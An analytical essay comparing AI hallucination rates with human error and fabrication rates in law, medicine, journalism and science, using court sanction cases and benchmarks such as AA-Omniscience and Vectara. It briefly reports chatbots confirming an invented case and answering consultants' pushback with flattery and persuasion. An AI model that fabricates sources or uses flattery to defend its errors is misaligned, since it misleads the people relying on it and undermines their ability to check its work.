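Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the database. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 so far in 2026. A smaller count by the barrister Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had reached 100 suspected or confirmed British cases by October.

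These totals don't show how often lawyers file fabrications, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a payment in 158, with a median payment of $3,000. People representing themselves, who have the most to gain from a free legal assistant, account for another 885 American entries, more than any other group.

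The largest payment Vaquill found in an American lawyer's case came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Three briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. When the other side pointed them out, the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, removed them and refiled his argument. The judge described this as an attempted cover-up. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that Brigandi had to pay $80,000 in legal fees and about $15,000 in fines. A local lawyer had to pay another $14,000, and the judge dismissed the lawsuit for good.

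In these cases the courts punish a person's failure to check, and often the evasions that followed, rather than the tool's error. The clearest example is a Nebraska criminal appeal decided on 4 December 2026, in which the lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the state's supreme court never established where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court referred her to its disciplinary counsel anyway, because lawyers have to verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

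The origin of the error also made little difference in *Farris*, a 2026 federal appeal in which a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool made for lawyers. AEI reports that the court held that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". Another federal appeals court considered a special rule for AI and decided that its existing rules were enough. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, that court later imposed a $2,500 penalty on a lawyer whose brief contained 16 fabricated quotations. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) concluded that the lawyer had taken no steps to verify her factual claims and then gave misleading answers about her use of AI. Vaquill quotes Elrod as saying that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty.

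Having mostly sound citations does not help a lawyer either. In *LeTennier*, a lawyer filed 23 fabricated cases during an appeal, more than half of them after his opponent had pointed out the problem. He estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. Fisher called that "simply unacceptable" even if it were true, and the court fined the lawyer $5,000. Fisher also said that courts may punish a fake citation even when the legal principle it is cited for is correct. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers still win such cases because they were right on the merits.

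Relying on Amodei's remark is a problem because a good average doesn't satisfy the professional standard if the remaining errors include fabrications. But courts haven't required that AI systems never fabricate. They have come close to requiring that of filings, and lawyers may still use a tool that fabricates as long as someone catches the fabrications before filing.

### Whether the standard transfers to machines

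A journalist who makes up a quotation knows that nobody said it, so the response is severe partly because she lied. A language model probably doesn't intend to deceive, which removes one reason for severity. But the harms that Castel listed occur whether or not anyone meant to deceive. They include the opponent's wasted time and money, the client's loss of arguments based on real cases, and damage to the reputations of judges whose names appear on fake opinions.

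Professional accountability is harder to apply to AI. Clients tolerate honest mistakes partly because a professional has a license and a reputation to lose, which gives her a reason to be careful. A Colorado lawyer had to stop practicing for 90 days because he discovered before a hearing that his citations were fake, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern. No court can do that to a chatbot. The court in *Mata* penalized two lawyers and their firm, but the penalty didn't change ChatGPT for the next lawyer who used it. Making the company liable would restore some of the pressure to be careful, though whether the law does so is a separate question.

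Amodei's concession that models err in "more surprising ways" weakens his comparison, because professions have designed their checks around the ways people usually fail. A supervisor looks harder at work by a junior who seems unsure or is working outside her field. LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than 25 years and read only for grammar, which was a poor check by any standard but also shows what kind of error he expected. Schwartz had access to free websites that would display a real decision, and he couldn't find *Varghese*, yet he looked for other explanations and didn't consider that the case was invented.

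It therefore matters whether a person could have caught the error. Lawyers can nearly always catch an invented case by looking it up, and an opponent and a judge will often do so too. Elrod warns that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognize. Finding one requires opening the decision and searching for the words. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home may have no comparable way to check the answer, and no opponent with a reason to check it.

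Questioning a chatbot is a poor way to check its answers. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in two legal databases. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which management consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasive techniques such as flattery. A supervisor would soon stop trusting a junior employee who responded to corrections that way.

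Courts compare AI to a lawyer's assistant. Fisher writes that lawyers must check AI output as they would check the work of a paralegal or an intern. The comparison is sensible for a tool that drafts documents for a lawyer, and it suggests tolerating errors that the lawyer can reasonably be expected to find. But a firm that found a paralegal making up cases, even occasionally, would probably dismiss her rather than just check her work more carefully. The comparison also doesn't support leniency when a chatbot answers the public directly, because the chatbot has then taken the lawyer's place and no lawyer is checking its answers.

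### The same rate across millions of answers

Suppose a lawyer cites 1,000 cases a year for 40 years and invents one citation in every 100,000. Of the 40,000 citations in her career, she will invent 0.4 on average. If the errors are independent, about two in three such lawyers will never invent a case (0.99999^40,000 ≈ 0.67). A chatbot with the same error rate that supplies 5 million citations a day will invent an average of 50 a day, or 18,250 a year.

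The chatbot invents far more cases than a single lawyer because it does far more work. Its 1.825 billion citations a year equal the output of 1.825 million lawyers making 1,000 citations each, who at the same error rate would also invent 18,250 cases. If the chatbot only replaces citations that lawyers would have made anyway, the total number of invented cases doesn't change. Scale adds errors only when the chatbot produces work that nobody would otherwise have done, and then it adds useful work too. A large number of errors is therefore not enough by itself to justify a stricter standard for machines.

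The stronger argument from scale is that a model's errors may not be independent. If 1,000 lawyers research the same question separately, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, about 10 will be wrong, and colleagues or opponents who got it right can correct them. If they all rely on one model that has the same error rate and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The average is still 10 errors, but when the model is wrong, the opponent who might have noticed has the same wrong answer, and the judge may too.

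Real models fall between these extremes, since the same model can give different answers to the same question, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. One advantage of shared errors is that a company can correct them for all its users at once, whereas nobody can retrain a million lawyers overnight. But someone has to find the error and report it, and the company has to be willing to fix it.

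### Double standards

People judge machines more harshly than humans in some circumstances. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In several of their experiments, participants could earn money by accurately predicting how well business students would do. They had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, sometimes their own. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen its forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

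Later research found that the aversion has limits. The same team reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. With language models, too much trust may be the more common problem, since false claims from chatbots can be as persuasive to undecided people as true ones.

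Other studies measured the double standard more directly. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu estimated from a 2019 survey that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023) studied mistakes in government services and found that people were more likely to expect other algorithms to fail after an algorithm made a mistake than to expect other officials to fail after a person did.

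Dietvorst's participants were wrong not to choose the forecaster with the better record, since only accuracy affected their earnings and a bad forecast cost them the same whoever made it. A patient choosing whether a doctor or a program should read a scan is in much the same position if a trial has measured the accuracy of both. Preferring a less accurate doctor because the program once made a strange mistake would be a bias that could kill the patient.

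Longoni's participants had a better case, at least in part, for generalizing from one AI failure to others. A failure in one service is good evidence about others that run on the same model, but much weaker evidence about an unrelated program from another company.

Reasonable care can also require a stricter standard for machines, because they can take some precautions more cheaply than people. Suppose an invented citation costs $3,000, the median payment in Vaquill's figures. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and looking up a case takes a minute, the check costs $5. By Hand's formula, the check is worth making if more than 1 citation in 600 is invented, since $5 is 1/600 of $3,000. If a program can do the same lookup for one cent, the check is worth making at any rate above 1 in 300,000. Both thresholds should be lower, because $3,000 leaves out much of the harm to opponents and courts,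 and judges expect lawyers to check every citation anyway. But under the formula, the program would still have to check at error rates where a person would be excused.

The same reasoning doesn't justify demanding perfection on an ambiguous scan, where no database contains the answer and a second look may be as uncertain as the first. A program that misreads such scans less often than a good radiologist meets the standard patients already accept, unless its errors do more damage than the radiologist's because they are so similar to one another or so hard to notice.

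## How often human professionals err and how often they fabricate

A hospital can't tell whether a program reads scans as well as its doctors until it knows how often the doctors are wrong. Researchers have counted the ordinary errors of doctors, medical authors and journalists for decades, and the rates are high. Fabrication seems to be much rarer, but it is harder to count because people who make things up try to hide it.

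### Missed diagnoses

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because doctors miss a disease or find it too late. The researchers began with three groups of dangerous diseases: vascular events such as strokes, infections, and cancers. Data from 2012 to 2014 showed about 13.7 million new cases a year. Using error rates from earlier clinical studies, they calculated that doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of these cases, and that 4.4% of all the patients were seriously harmed as a result.

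That comes to about 600,000 people. The three groups cause roughly 76% of the serious harm from misdiagnosis, so the total for all diseases is about 795,000 (13.7 million × 0.044 ÷ 0.758). The researchers give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and more cautious assumptions lowered the estimate to 549,000.

The 11.1% is a share of patients who had one of these diseases, not of all diagnoses. It also leaves out cases where a doctor diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. Studies that count differently get different rates. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients (15%), five of whom suffered major harm. According to *Framing diagnostic error*, Newman-Toker's group put the rate at 5.7% of visits to American emergency departments.

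Ten organizations of emergency doctors objected to the emergency department report, questioning its sources and its interpretation of the data. According to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*, one reason errors are hard to define in emergency care is that the main goal is often to find and treat whatever threatens the patient's life, not to reach a diagnosis. A doctor who rules out a heart attack and sends the patient home without an explanation for the pain may have done the job well.

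These figures are only a rough guide to how often doctors state falsehoods, because a doctor can make a serious error, such as ordering a scan a week too late, without saying anything false.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Citations allow a closer comparison with chatbots. Since the 1980s, researchers have checked whether the sources cited in medical journals support what the articles say. They call any claim that cites a source a "quotation", even a paraphrase. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had a content error. They estimated that 11.9% of references had a serious error, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all.

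One of the earliest studies, from 1985, found a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose cited sources never mentioned the syndrome. An article also referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which the study counted as a minor error.

Ten years later, Baethge and Jergas repeated their analysis with 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025) puts the total error rate at 16.9% and the rate of serious errors at 8.0%, and finds no improvement since the 1980s. An article often cites the same reference several times, so dividing the number of errors by the number of references overstates the error rate. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this, the 28 studies in their original analysis gave a total error rate of 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*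 makes a similar correction and arrives at 14.5%.

On these figures, an article with 50 references, each cited about 1.56 times, contains about six claims that the cited sources don't support (78 × 0.08 ≈ 6). Most of these articles had passed peer review, but a chatbot that made the same errors would be hallucinating under the broad definition. Demanding that AI never cite an inadequate source sets a standard that medical researchers have not come close to meeting.

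We can learn almost nothing about invented sources from these studies, however. In their 2015 calculation, Jergas and Baethge left out any reference so faulty that nobody could find the source. An author who made up a paper could therefore have appeared more accurate than one who misreported a real paper.

### Newspaper stories

For a study published in 1936, Mitchell Charnley sent 1,000 newspaper articles to people named in them and asked them to mark the mistakes. They found errors in 46%. Scott Maier used the same method for an American study, published in 2005, of 4,800 articles from 14 newspapers, and received 3,287 replies. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compared his results with two new surveys. The people in the stories reported at least one factual error in 48% of the American articles and 60% of the Swiss ones. The Italian figure was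 52%, but only 15% of the Italians replied.

Some sources cite a higher figure, 61%, for the American study. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that this figure includes subjective complaints, for example that a story was sensationalized or left out something essential.

Most of the factual errors were small. The Americans rated them 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). People in the news may also see an error where the reporter sees a difference of opinion. But researchers in Ireland who checked 54 newspaper items themselves found errors in 29, which is close to the rate in the surveys.

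Half of all stories can contain an error even if few of their statements are wrong. Suppose each story makes 30 checkable statements, and each statement is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. If 48% of stories contain an error, about 2% of statements are wrong (1 − 0.52^(1/30) ≈ 0.022). For the same reason, a chatbot's long answers are more likely to contain an error than its short ones.

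Newspapers correct very few of their mistakes. Slate reports on a later study by Maier in which fewer than 2% of the stories with errors led to a correction. In that study, 130 people said they had asked for one, and the newspapers printed four.

The people quoted in the American stories said that 21% of the stories misquoted them. Some of those quotations may have been invented, but the surveys can't distinguish invention from bad notes. They also miss invented sources, because the researchers could survey only people whose addresses they found.

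### Scientists who make up data

The best evidence about fabrication comes from surveys that ask scientists whether they have done it. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined seven such surveys and estimated that 1.97% of scientists had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, with a margin of error from 0.86% to 4.45%. Only part of that figure is fabrication, because some questions also covered changing real data to improve a result. The estimate was 1.06% in the four surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification".

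The true share is probably higher, because people who have faked data have reason to deny it. Among biomedical trainees in San Diego, 4.9% said they had modified results, but 81% said they would cherry-pick, leave out or invent data to get funding or a publication. In surveys that asked about colleagues, about 14% of scientists knew of someone who had fabricated, falsified or altered data. That figure may overstate the share of offenders, because several people can report the same one.

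*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) used a method called randomized response to encourage more honest answers. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads mark "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 520 of 1,000 people mark "yes", about 500 did so because of the coin. The remaining 20 come from the 500 or so who answered honestly, so the rate is about 4%, and nobody can tell which individuals confessed.

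An estimated 4.3% of the 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands who completed the survey had fabricated data in the previous three years, and 4.2% had falsified it. These rates are higher than Fanelli's, although they cover three years instead of a whole career. They are also uncertain, because only 21% of researchers replied at the institutions where the team could calculate a response rate, and because a few people who misunderstand the instructions can noticeably change estimates of misconduct this low.

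Proven cases are much rarer. Fanelli cites two rates based on frauds confirmed by the US government, 1 in 100,000 scientists and 1 in 10,000. Journals had retracted about 0.02% of papers in PubMed, a large index of medical research, for misconduct. Such counts miss most of the problem because colleagues often don't report what they see. In the surveys that asked, someone had taken action in only about half of the suspected cases.

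### Invented quotations and court cases

Journalism has had famous fabricators, but there are no comparable surveys of journalists. In 2003 The New York Times found problems, including invention and plagiarism, in at least 36 of the 73 articles that its reporter Jayson Blair had written since the previous October. In 1998 The New Republic concluded that at least 27 of the 41 articles Stephen Glass wrote for it contained invented material. Both men fabricated repeatedly before anyone stopped them, which matches Fanelli's observation that scientists guilty of misconduct have usually committed it more than once. But these scandals don't show how many other journalists occasionally invent a quotation.

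There is even less evidence about fake court citations from before chatbots. Charlotin's database can't provide a baseline, because it covers only cases that involve AI. Courts did punish lawyers for distorting real decisions. In 2003, an American appeals court upheld a reprimand of a government lawyer who had cut inconvenient words from the opinions she quoted.

Wholly invented cases seem to have been unusual before 2023. Judge Castel called the situation "an unprecedented circumstance" when he first ordered Mata's lawyers to explain themselves that year. Schwartz, who had practiced law for about 30 years, was just as surprised. Their surprise is reasonable evidence that judges and lawyers rarely came across invented cases, but weaker evidence that lawyers rarely filed them, because few people would have suspected one then.

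### Honest false memories

Blair and Glass knowingly made things up, which a language model probably doesn't do. The nearest human equivalent to a hallucination is a false memory, which the person believes is true.

In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". When the students wrote down the words they remembered, they included a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep", about 40% of the time. The false word fits the context, much as an invented birthday has the right format. The lists were designed to produce this error, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often people misremember things at work.

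Professionals have false memories too. In 2015 the American network NBC suspended its news anchor Brian Williams for six months because he had said on air that ground fire hit the helicopter carrying him in Iraq in 2003, when it had hit another helicopter. Williams said he had confused the two. Some viewers thought he was lying, and outsiders couldn't be sure, but the audience heard a false story either way.

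False memories rarely lead lawyers to cite invented cases in court filings, because lawyers normally look up the volume and page numbers and would find that the case doesn't exist. The comparison with human memory is therefore a reason to tolerate some fabrication from a chatbot that answers from memory in conversation, but not from a research tool that could have consulted a database.

### The same task for people and AI

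Since 2025, several teams have given people and language models the same task and asked experts to judge the results without telling them who wrote which. Most of this work is in medicine. The studies tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and a commercial product from 2024, all of which newer models have surpassed, so the results are better evidence of how people and machines differ than of how accurate AI is today.

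*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 medical appointments. For each appointment, a doctor who had not been there and Suki, a note-writing program, each wrote a note from the recording. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes Suki. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) used 70 realistic but fictional patient records written by family doctors. A different doctor and GPT-4 then separately summarized each record in about 100 words.

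The other two studies used summaries that doctors had written in the course of their work. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own version of each of 292 reports on stays at a Dutch hospital. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues did the same with 99 one-sentence descriptions of emergency patients in San Francisco.

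| Study | Measure | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues | Notes with a hallucination | 20% | 31% |
| Shemtob and colleagues | Inaccuracies found in 70 summaries | 12 | 11 |
| Mehri and colleagues | Median score for correctness, out of 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Golchini and colleagues | Average score for accuracy, out of 5 | 3.40 | 4.18 |

AI did worse than human professionals in one study, better in another and about the same in two. In a smaller comparison of 18 pairs of clinic notes, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports slightly higher accuracy for the clinicians (4.83 out of 5) than for the AI (4.67).

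The most surprising number in the table comes from the study by Palm and colleagues, where reviewers found what they considered hallucinations in 20% of doctors' notes without knowing that a person had written them. This doesn't mean that doctors fabricate in a fifth of their notes, because the reviewers answered a yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracy was due to hallucinated content, so one unsupported detail counted as much as an invented illness. A single doctor wrote all the notes in each specialty, so a careless one could have raised the rate considerably. Still, the result suggests that "hallucination" is partly a name for machine errors, and that people would find more of it in human work if they looked.

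The study by Shemtob and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The reviewers labeled one of GPT-4's 11 inaccuracies a hallucination and none of the doctors' 12. In that one case, GPT-4 correctly wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine, but it invented the reason. It wrote that the disease was getting worse, while according to the record, the patient was tolerating the lower dose. A hurried doctor could make the same mistake. The reviewers weren't told who wrote each summary but guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so they may have used a harsher word for GPT-4's error.

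The San Francisco study, in which GPT-4o clearly beat the emergency doctors, may have counted some of the doctors' true statements as errors. Reviewers checked each sentence against the patient's earlier hospital records, which GPT-4o had also worked from, but the doctors had met the patients and could have learned things that weren't in those records. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases in which the doctor had described a different complaint from the one given to the model, but smaller differences of this kind may have remained. In early trials, GPT-4o also made the characteristic mistake of describing past events as part of the current visit, so the researchers added three examples of doctors' summaries to its instructions.

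Mehri and colleagues report that their reviewers noticed no hallucinations, but the reviewers didn't have the patients' full records, so a plausible invention would have been hard to spot. GPT-4o's summaries also averaged 124 words, against 204 for the doctors', which left less room for errors. Their main fault was leaving out information. Twenty of them scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those omitted how the patient's illness had developed. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries but only 85.3% of GPT-4o's.

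Leaving things out is not a consistent weakness of AI, though. Reviewers found Suki's notes more thorough than the doctors'. GPT-4's summaries of the fictional records were less likely to omit something important, but far more likely to include things the reader didn't need. How much a model leaves out probably depends heavily on its instructions, so these studies don't establish that people and models make different kinds of error.

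In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave law students a series of legal tasks to complete with or without AI. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves real legal sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, produced somewhat more. This fits the view that invented cases are an engineering problem, because access to real sources accounted for the difference between the two tools.

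### What the human record can support

The rates in these studies measure very different things. Newman-Toker and colleagues measured the share of sick patients whose diagnosis was missed or late. Baethge and Jergas measured the share of cited claims that contained errors, and Maier did the same for news stories. The surveys of fabrication measured the share of people who had fabricated at least once. Tests of AI usually measure the share of questions or answers on which the system errs, and some deliberately use hard questions.

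The mismatch between rates per person and rates per output matters most for fabrication. Suppose 100 researchers each publish six papers in three years, and four of them fabricate data. If each of the four does so in one paper, 4 of the 600 papers are affected, or about 0.7%. If they do so in every paper, 24 are affected, or 4%. The Dutch survey is compatible with both. By its measure, a chatbot that invents a source in one answer out of a million is a fabricator, just like one that does so in one answer out of ten.

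These figures therefore can't confirm or refute Amodei's suspicion that models hallucinate less often than people. Only Palm and colleagues counted hallucinations by people and AI in the same way across a whole set of documents. They found that the AI hallucinated more, though the product they tested is now two years old.

People who want AI never to make any error can't cite professionals as an example, since careful authors misreport their sources in about one citation out of six. But human behavior is a much weaker excuse for fabrication than for error. Most scientists say they have never made up data, and a judge with two decades on the bench found a brief full of imaginary cases unprecedented.

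## How often current AI systems hallucinate

Hallucination rates for AI models, like error rates for doctors, authors and journalists, are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Since late 2025, testers have published AI hallucination rates as low as 0.6% and as high as 91%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the testers asked and what they divided the errors by.

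### One model, three rates

One of the broadest current tests is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. To build the original version, described in *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had an AI program write questions from authoritative sources, then kept those they thought only an expert could answer. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident.

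One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A model that says it isn't certain has not attempted the question. The test combines these grades into two main figures:

net score = % correct − % incorrect

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

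The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has the highest net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%.

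Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, set to a medium amount of reasoning, has a hallucination rate of about 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon's net score is not among the top three, which start at 64, so its accuracy can't be much above 66%. If its accuracy is between 45% and 66%, Carbon gives wrong answers to 1.4% to 2.3% of all questions.

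| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 79% | 45–66% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers | 13% | 2–5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 4% |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers and is better at abstaining when it lacks the answer. Carbon leaves between a third and a half of the questions unanswered or partly answered. By the scoring formula for abstention, Carbon is the better choice if one wrong answer does more harm than about 1.2 to 3.5 correct answers do good, with the threshold depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. Google had not released Carbon to the public by mid-November, so most people can't use it yet.

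### A rate that rises as a model learns

The last row of the table is easy to misread. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% on the original test. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains that when the model didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of admitting it. The figure does not mean that 91% of all its answers were false.

This rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines the other 45. Its hallucination rate is 10%, because it gave wrong answers to 5 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 40 of the questions it used to decline, it makes the same 5 errors, but its rate rises to 5 out of 10, or 50%.

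The problem affects the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking that AI companies care about, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. Fable earns 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, it would earn 8.0 and 2.0, or 10.00 in total, so its index score would fall slightly even though it had answered more questions correctly.

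Giving models credit for declining to answer is still an improvement on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized, which rewarded only correct answers. But anyone setting a target should use wrong answers as a share of all questions, alongside coverage, because a model that learns more without making more errors will never look worse on those two measures.

### Summaries, conversations and news

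AA-Omniscience uses hard questions and doesn't let models look anything up, so its rates don't describe everyday use. Summarizing a document should be much easier, because the document contains the facts. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, ranks models by having them summarize documents and using a program to find statements the documents don't support. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* gives the leading results from October 2025. AntGroup's Finix S1-32B had unsupported statements in 0.6% of its summaries, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 0.7%.

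Those documents were short. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a new set that included much longer ones, from fields such as law and medicine. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models of the time, but all of them hallucinated in more than 10% of their summaries of the new set. A claim that a model hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its summaries therefore means little unless we know how long and difficult the documents were.

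Long conversations are harder still, since a model may build on its own earlier mistakes. Dongyang Fan and colleagues tested this in early 2026 with a benchmark called HalluHard. Its conversations start from 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and continue with follow-ups. The models have to cite sources, and the testers check whether each source exists and supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best, but still had a hallucination rate of about 30% across the checked claims. In many of the remaining errors, the cited source was real but did not support the claim.

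Answering questions about the news requires current facts and accurate sources. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. For example, some assistants still named Francis as pope after he had died.

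The 45% includes missing context and opinions presented as fact, so it is not a hallucination rate. An earlier BBC study came closer to measuring fabrication. It found that 13% of the quotations chatbots attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article, though this figure includes careless copying as well as invention.

In August 2025, OpenAI tested its new GPT-5 on a sample of real ChatGPT prompts with web search available. It found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses when the model reasoned before answering, compared with 22% for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. OpenAI was testing its own product, but people's real questions are a better guide to everyday experience than questions chosen for their difficulty.

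Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so their rates are poor estimates of how often a chatbot errs today. The differences between tasks are more likely to have lasted. A system that does very well on short summaries can still do badly when it must find its own sources and keep track of a long conversation.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

Companies that sell legal research tools have made stronger promises than the makers of general chatbots. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, an early version of a study from Stanford and Yale, quotes several, including LexisNexis's advertisement for "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" and Casetext's claim that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts". Both companies relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents in a database and the model then writes an answer based on them.

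*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions in 2024. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, in 43%. Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but the tools still hallucinated far more often than their advertising suggested.

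Some of the questions contained a false premise. For example, the researchers asked Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the premise and added more false information. Another Thomson Reuters tool made up a provision in the federal bankruptcy rules.

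LexisNexis's promise may have been accurate in a narrow sense, because a linked citation leads to a document that exists. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will probably also expect the document to support the answer. A tool can nearly meet the zero-fabrication requirement and still misdescribe real cases.

### Legal work that gets no credit if it misleads

A newer test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, has AI systems do a lawyer's work instead of answering questions about law. Harvey, which makes AI for law firms, released it in 2026. A typical task is to review the contracts of a company that is being sold and report which ones the sale would affect. Graders use a long list of criteria, and the system passes only if it meets every one. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains that the standard is this strict because one missed risk could ruin the deal, so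 a memo that catches eight of ten serious risks isn't 80% useful.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations. It uses 120 unpublished tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, with a median of 55 criteria per task. One AI judge compares the finished work with the source documents and lists possible false statements. A second judge reexamines each statement and dismisses any that were wrongly flagged. The task scores zero if any remaining hallucination is material, meaning that it would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

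The table gives some of the results. The word in brackets is how much reasoning the model was set to do.

| System | Tasks passed, after the hallucination check | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
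| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (medium) | 6.4% | 89.3% | 0.56 |

OpenAI's Astra for Law had the top score, 20.8%. Hallucination explains very little of why that score is so low. The system produced only about four material hallucinations across 120 tasks, or 0.03 per task. It failed most of the other tasks because it missed at least one of dozens of criteria.

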